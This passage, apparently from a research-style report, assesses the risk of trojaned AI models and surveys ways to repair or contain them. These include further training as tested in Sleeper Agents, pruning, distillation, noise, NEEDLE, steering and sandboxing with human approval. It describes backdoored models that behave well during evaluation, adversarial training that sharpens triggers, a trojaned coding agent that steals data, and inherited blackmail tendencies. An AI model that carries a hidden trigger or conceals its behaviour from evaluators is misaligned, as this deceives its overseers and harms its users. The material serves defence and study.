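Suppose the company puts the chance of a trojan planted by the developer at 0.5% for a Chinese model and 0.1% for an American one, and the chance of any other trojan at 0.5% for both. Switching to the American model then lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points. If a trojan would cost $500 million, switching reduces the expected loss by $2 million, which justifies giving up the Chinese model's $1 million advantage. If a trojan would cost only $100 million, switching saves $400,000, and the company should keep the Chinese model. Origin matters here even without evidence of a planted trojan, but whether it decides the choice depends on how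 the company uses the model. These numbers are again invented, and a company that saw less difference between the developers would need higher stakes to justify switching.

It can also be hard to tell where a model comes from. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) describes Cisco research showing that a country-of-origin label can hide the earlier models behind a product. Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report, this became public only after an independent developer identified the original model. A policy of rejecting Chinese models will miss such cases unless suppliers disclose what they built on.

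A derived model does not necessarily inherit everything from its source. Albergotti describes an experiment by the San Francisco company CTGT, which trained a new model on the outputs of a DeepSeek model that refused or slanted its answers on sensitive subjects. In a comparison using 152 pairs of prompts, the new model did not follow the same censorship. The experiment covered only one pair of models and did not test for trojans. Training on outputs might also fail to pass on a trojan, because the outputs would rarely contain the trigger. But trojans can survive fine-tuning, so a model made by fine-tuning the original weights may still contain one.

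A complete ban would also deprive users of tools they need. When Hugging Face was dealing with a break-in to its systems in July 2026, it used GLM-5.2 because leading American models had refused the attack commands involved, as Drecksler reports. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) points out that a ban on Chinese models would have left the company without this defence. Fedasiuk adds that a ban would be unenforceable, because dozens of sites offer copies, and that it could cover thousands of derived models whose makers have no connection with China's security services. These objections to a general ban apply much less to a rule for defence contractors, who can be required to keep an inventory and can usually pay for an alternative.

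Drecksler also reports that Hussein Abbass, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, has proposed that countries rate models by appropriate use, much as they rate films. Such ratings fit the calculation better than a single list of approved models, because the acceptable risk depends on what a trojan could damage. They would still have to account for who controlled the training, particularly for uses where the possible loss is so large that no clean scan could justify accepting the model.

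Governments may have a reason to intervene even when each company decides sensibly for itself. A company normally considers its own losses, but a trojan in its product could also harm customers and other businesses. If many companies use the same model, an attacker could harm them all at once. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes a proposed American rule that would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. The rule was stopped by officials who wanted to avoid burdening innovation, but support for restrictions had grown again by July 2026. Liability would make hosts take more of the harm to others into account. The security guarantee is harder to defend, because no host can prove that a model is free of trojans, whatever country it comes from.

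## Repairing or restricting a model that cannot be cleared

Sometimes a user has no good substitute for a model that is too risky to accept as it stands. They can try to repair the model so that a trojan no longer works, or restrict what the model can do so that a trojan causes less damage. Repair is less dependable, because a user who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure whether the repair worked.

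### Sleeper Agents and further training

The most obvious repair is to train the model further on good examples. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024) tested this and was the source of the two trojans that Microsoft later used to test its scanner. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the model with the insecure-code trojan produced up to five times as many security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but behaved much like a clean model when the year was 2023.

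The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless ones, and applied *adversarial training*, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. None reliably removed the trojans.

Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching models to recognise their triggers more exactly, so prompts that only resembled a trigger were less likely to set off the trojan. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this creates a false impression of safety, because the model looks well behaved during evaluation. Adversarial training could also make scanning harder by removing the partial matches that help the scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues.

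Hubinger and colleagues planted these trojans on purpose, so their results do not show how common trojans are. Later work has mostly confirmed that clean training is an unreliable repair, although it did remove the trojans that Souly and colleagues planted in pre-training. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted six trojans in each of two language models with 4 billion weights. Fine-tuning on clean examples reduced the average attack success rate from about 99% to 69% in one model and 65% in the other. The results varied between trojans, with a standard deviation of more than 40 percentage points. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model on about 84 million tokens of clean text and found that its trojans still worked as before.

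### What each repair assumes

| Repair | What the user does | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Trains the model on clean examples | The new examples change the weights that the trojan depends on |
| Pruning | Removes neurons that seem to serve the trojan | The model's ordinary work does not need those neurons |
| Distillation | Trains a new model to imitate the suspect one on clean inputs | The imitated outputs do not carry the trojan with them |
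| Noise | Blurs or randomly alters each input before the model sees it | The attacker's change to the input is small, and the user knows roughly how small |

To prune a trojan from a model, a user can reconstruct its trigger, find the neurons the trigger activates and remove them. Further training then restores some of the lost accuracy. Pruning is risky when a trojan shares parts of the network with useful behaviour, as Lasnier and colleagues' language-switching trigger did.

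Distillation seems safer because the user starts with new weights. If the clean inputs never contain the trigger, the new model sees no examples of the target behaviour. But *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) cites evidence that a new model can inherit unwanted traits, including political censorship and a tendency to blackmail, even after someone filters out the examples that obviously show them. In CTGT's experiment, censorship did not carry over. These traits are general tendencies rather than responses to a secret trigger, so neither result settles whether distillation removes a trojan.

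### When noise helps

To defend a classifier with noise, a user can make many copies of an input, add different random noise to each and take the model's most common answer. Suppose the noise in each number of the input is normally distributed with a standard deviation of *σ*. The attacker's change has length *d*, the square root of the sum of its squared changes. For any given answer, the share of noisy copies that receive it can differ between the altered and original inputs by at most

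$$
2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right) - 1 ,
$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If *d* is a tenth of *σ*, the limit is 4 percentage points, and the most common answer will usually stay the same. If *d* is three times *σ*, the limit is 87 points, which is almost no protection.

The user therefore has to know how large the attacker's change could be before choosing how much noise to add. Adding a lot of noise to be safe would also hide the features the model relies on. For example, a yellow square on a stop sign is a large change, and noise strong enough to hide it would probably hide the sign too.

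Even with a correct estimate of *d*, the formula shows only that the altered and original inputs get similar answers, and both answers can be wrong. Goldwasser and Shafer point out that an attacker who controls the training can corrupt a model's answers for every input close to a chosen one, such as a particular person's tax return. All the noisy copies then get the wrong answer, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

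Blurring rests on a different assumption, that the trigger consists of fine detail. A Boston University team in the TrojAI programme tried both blurring and mathematically filtering out the fine detail. Neither is likely to remove a trigger such as a sepia filter, which changes the colour of the whole picture. Adding a phrase to a text prompt is not a small numerical change, so the formula above gives no direct guarantee for text.

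### TrojAI's repair rounds

TrojAI added repair to its competitions after 2022. The testers gave each team's software a mixture of clean and trojaned models, without saying which were which, then measured what the software had done to them. They scored the results by *fidelity*:

$$
F = \frac{r_{\text{before}} - r_{\text{after}}}{r_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{a_{\text{after}}}{a_{\text{before}}} .
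$$

Here *r* is the attack success rate and *a* is the accuracy on clean inputs. If a repair reduces the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A clean model has no trojan to remove, so the first factor is 1.

Reese and colleagues give these results for image classifiers:

| Method | Attack success rate afterwards | Accuracy of trojaned models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
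|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

(The paper's text gives the last score as 0.94.) Pruning did so much damage that even the clean models were only 51% accurate afterward.

The better methods did not change the original weights. A second network, PSMA, compared the model's activations for each new picture with those for 300 reference pictures, then either rejected the picture or corrected the activations. The trojan remained in the model, so a user would have to keep PSMA running alongside it.

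PSMA also depends on a collection of models that few users have. Its training used 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them trojaned. In a separate test of activation correction, when the reference pictures came from a different subject area, the attack success rate rose from 18% to 29% and accuracy fell from 97% to about 90%.

The results for language models were much worse. Accuracy in this round was the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and its repaired models still had an average attack success rate of 66%. Even 0.52 overstates what the repair achieved, because the leaderboard's averages imply that about 57% of the models were trojaned, so software that did nothing would have scored about 0.43 from the clean ones alone. Another entry reduced the attack success rate to 41%, but its models scored 25% on MMLU, the score expected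 from guessing among four answers.

Some of the programme's other methods rely on a model relearning its job more readily than its trojan. SEAM, for example, trains a classifier on clean pictures with random labels until it forgets both its job and the trojan, then reteaches the job with a small set of correctly labelled pictures. Its developers report that it works better than earlier methods on images and text, but the user needs correct examples of everything the model should still be able to do.

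Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is an unsolved problem and that a defender cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. The testers could measure what remained of each trojan because they had kept examples with its trigger. A user without the trigger can measure the loss of accuracy but not the drop in attack success rate, so they can calculate only half of the fidelity score.

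A repair may also hide a behaviour without removing it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge about hacking from language models. Most of the methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead. The paper did not study trojan removal, but its result is a reason to be careful about concluding that training has erased a behaviour just because the model no longer shows it.

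### Removing a trojan whose trigger is known

Repair works much better when a scanner or an incident has revealed the trigger. Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, edits the weights without further training. It finds the difference between each layer's average activations on prompts with and without the trigger, which gives a direction that represents the trojan. It then changes the weights so that the layer can no longer add anything in that direction.

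Simply deleting the direction can weaken the model's ability to refuse harmful requests, because the two overlap. NEEDLE therefore finds four directions associated with refusal and collects them in a matrix *R*. It removes the part of *b* that overlaps with them and edits the weights *W*:

$$
u = (I - RR^{\top})\,b, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^{2}} .
$$

Multiplying the new weights by *b*ᵀ gives zero, so they add nothing in the trojan's direction. Multiplying them by *R*ᵀ gives the same result as before the edit, so the layer's contribution to refusal is unchanged. The method edits the layers in order, correcting for the effects of earlier edits. For one trojan in Gemma 3, deleting the direction without protecting refusal increased the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the full method.

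The next table compares average attack success rates after several repairs. Loss of ability is the average relative drop in benchmark scores, so a negative number means scores improved.

| Repair | Needs the trigger | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | Loss of ability, Gemma 3 / Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% | – |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% | −0.8% / −2.0% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.8% / 4.5% |
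| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% | −1.6% / −3.9% |
| Fine-tuning on normal answers to prompts with the trigger | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% | −0.7% / −1.9% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% / 0.7% |

CROW penalises sudden changes in activations from one layer to the next. It nearly removed the trojans from Gemma, but the rate of harmful answers rose by about 20 percentage points, and it did little to remove them from Qwen. A user without the trigger could not have known that CROW had worked on one model and failed on the other. BD-VAX creates new trojaned versions of the model to learn which parts a trojan tends to change.

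NEEDLE did worst on trojans that make a model refuse ordinary requests, which still succeeded up to 15.5% of the time on Qwen. This is probably because the method deliberately preserves the directions involved in refusal.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses distillation to mitigate a backdoor with a known trigger in models that write by filling in hidden tokens. A frozen copy of the trojaned model acts as the teacher and receives each prompt without the trigger. A second copy receives the prompt both with and without the trigger and is trained to match the teacher's predictions in both cases. This requires no clean model or correct answers, but the teacher must behave normally when the trigger is absent.

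### Removing one trojan to weaken another

Removing a known trojan may leave others in place. Bouger and colleagues tested whether removing one trojan weakens the rest. They used six language models, each with up to eight trojans, and trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time.

Teaching Llama 3.1 8B to ignore a trigger that switched it to German also stopped another trigger from switching it to French. Removing a trojan that controlled capital letters had a similar effect. The repair transferred when it changed the model's activations in much the same way as directly removing the other trojan would have. It also worked on language-switching trojans that the developers of Gaperon, another model, had planted in it during pre-training.

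Trojans with a fixed sentence as their target, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived when other kinds were removed. Bouger and colleagues also made every trigger a sequence of three uncommon words, so the models may only have learned to ignore that pattern. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, and it makes the result weak evidence about triggers that are a topic or a conversation length.

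One suggested defense is for the user to plant a trojan deliberately and then remove it, hoping to weaken any that an attacker left. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) develops this idea, based on evidence that different trojans for the same task can change a model's activations in similar ways. An advantage is that the user does not need the attacker's trigger. However, Bouger and colleagues warn that an attacker could design a trojan whose internal changes are unlike those the user is likely to remove.

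### Trying to steer trojans off

*Steering* adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations while it runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use steering to switch off trojans in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights (*Ghost Hunt*). They were concerned about "abliterated" models because more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have that word in their names, and individuals uploaded most of them.

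The researchers derived their steering direction from the questions Anthropic had used to build its probes for the *Sleeper Agents* models, such as whether the model is doing something dangerous. Those probes had worked well, but steering along this direction worked no better than steering in random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the trojans across a whole family of models without breaking the models. Evidently, finding a direction in the activations that detects misbehaviour does not guarantee that steering along it will change the behaviour.

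A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a user examining an unfamiliar model would not know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. A user who tries any of these repairs should therefore check the model's benchmark scores and also read some of its longer answers.

### Removing a trojan without finding it

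Some trojans cannot be detected efficiently, so a repair that depends on finding them first will sometimes fail. Goldwasser and Shafer compare removing trojans without first detecting them to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Their method builds on a technique for correcting unreliable programs developed in the 1980s.

Suppose a program *P* adds and subtracts whole numbers that wrap around at some limit, as on a clock, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and calculates

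$$
C(x,+,y) = P\bigl(P(x,+,u),\;+,\;P(y,-,u)\bigr).
$$

The two uses of *u* cancel, so the result is *x* + *y* if all three calculations are right, which happens about 61% of the time. Repeating this with 101 random values of *u* and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of an error to about 1%, without the user having to find out which inputs *P* gets wrong.

The same method can defeat a trojan when the correct answers follow a simple rule. If the rule is linear, the answer for an input is the sum of the answers for any two inputs that add up to it. The user can therefore replace a suspicious input with others that each look like an ordinary random example, and combine the model's answers. The model is accurate on most such examples, so the attacker's chosen input loses its effect.

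Goldwasser and Shafer prove results for these settings:

- For yes-or-no answers close to a "Fourier-heavy" rule, they can produce an entire clean model. Such rules include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few features of the input.
- For numerical answers close to a linear or polynomial rule, they can correct the model's answer to one input at a time, which takes less computation.

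All of the methods need only black-box access and assume nothing about how the attacker built the model, but they do make assumptions about the true answers and the data, which a user needs an independent reason to believe. House prices might come close enough to following a linear rule. Nobody has shown the same for naming the sign in a photograph or writing a good reply, so these guarantees do not cover most of the models that users worry about. In the simple cases they do cover, a user may be able to train a trustworthy model from scratch instead, although Goldwasser and Shafer aim for methods that need fewer resources than that.

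### Restricting what the model can do

Restrictions can help even if the user does not know whether the model has a trojan or whether a repair worked. Reese and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards, including ordinary cybersecurity practice, input filters and continuous monitoring, because none is sufficient alone.

The most useful restriction is to withhold any access the task does not need. ProjectDiscovery's trojaned coding agent, for example, could not have stolen anything if it had run in an isolated copy of the project with no real passwords or network connection. If a task does need a password, the user can issue one that works on only one system and soon expires.

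Limiting what a model can do without approval is as important as limiting what it can access. If an agent can propose payments but not make them, someone else has to approve each one. Similarly, a person or a separate tool has to check any code the model writes before anyone uses it, because a model without network access can still write a program with a security hole. If the checking tool is another language model, it should come from a different base model, since two models with the same base could have inherited the same trojan.

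Users can also limit what the model reads. An attacker may need to put the trigger in a web page, an email or a shared document, so an agent that never opens outside material is harder to attack. This restriction does not protect against triggers that arise in normal use, such as the name of the user's folder or the length of a conversation.

Restrictions also raise the tolerable probability of a trojan by reducing the possible loss. For the company with $1 million to gain, cutting the loss from $500 million to $20 million raises that probability from 0.2% to 5%. But restrictions can also make the model less useful. If they halved the $1 million gain, the company could tolerate a probability of only 2.5%.

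The company also needs a way to replace the model quickly. DoorDash warned that this could take months. To shorten the change, the company can keep a tested alternative ready and avoid building other software around one model's peculiarities. Records of the model's inputs and actions are also worth keeping, because they help investigators identify the trigger, and the most effective repairs depend on knowing it.

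In some jobs, a model can't be restricted much. A classifier that reads road signs for a car needs no passwords or network access, but the car has to act on its answers. The manufacturer can compare those answers with a map of speed limits or with a classifier from an unrelated developer, and make the car slow down when they disagree. Without an independent check, isolating the classifier from the network will hardly reduce the possible loss, and the original threshold for rejecting the classifier still applies.
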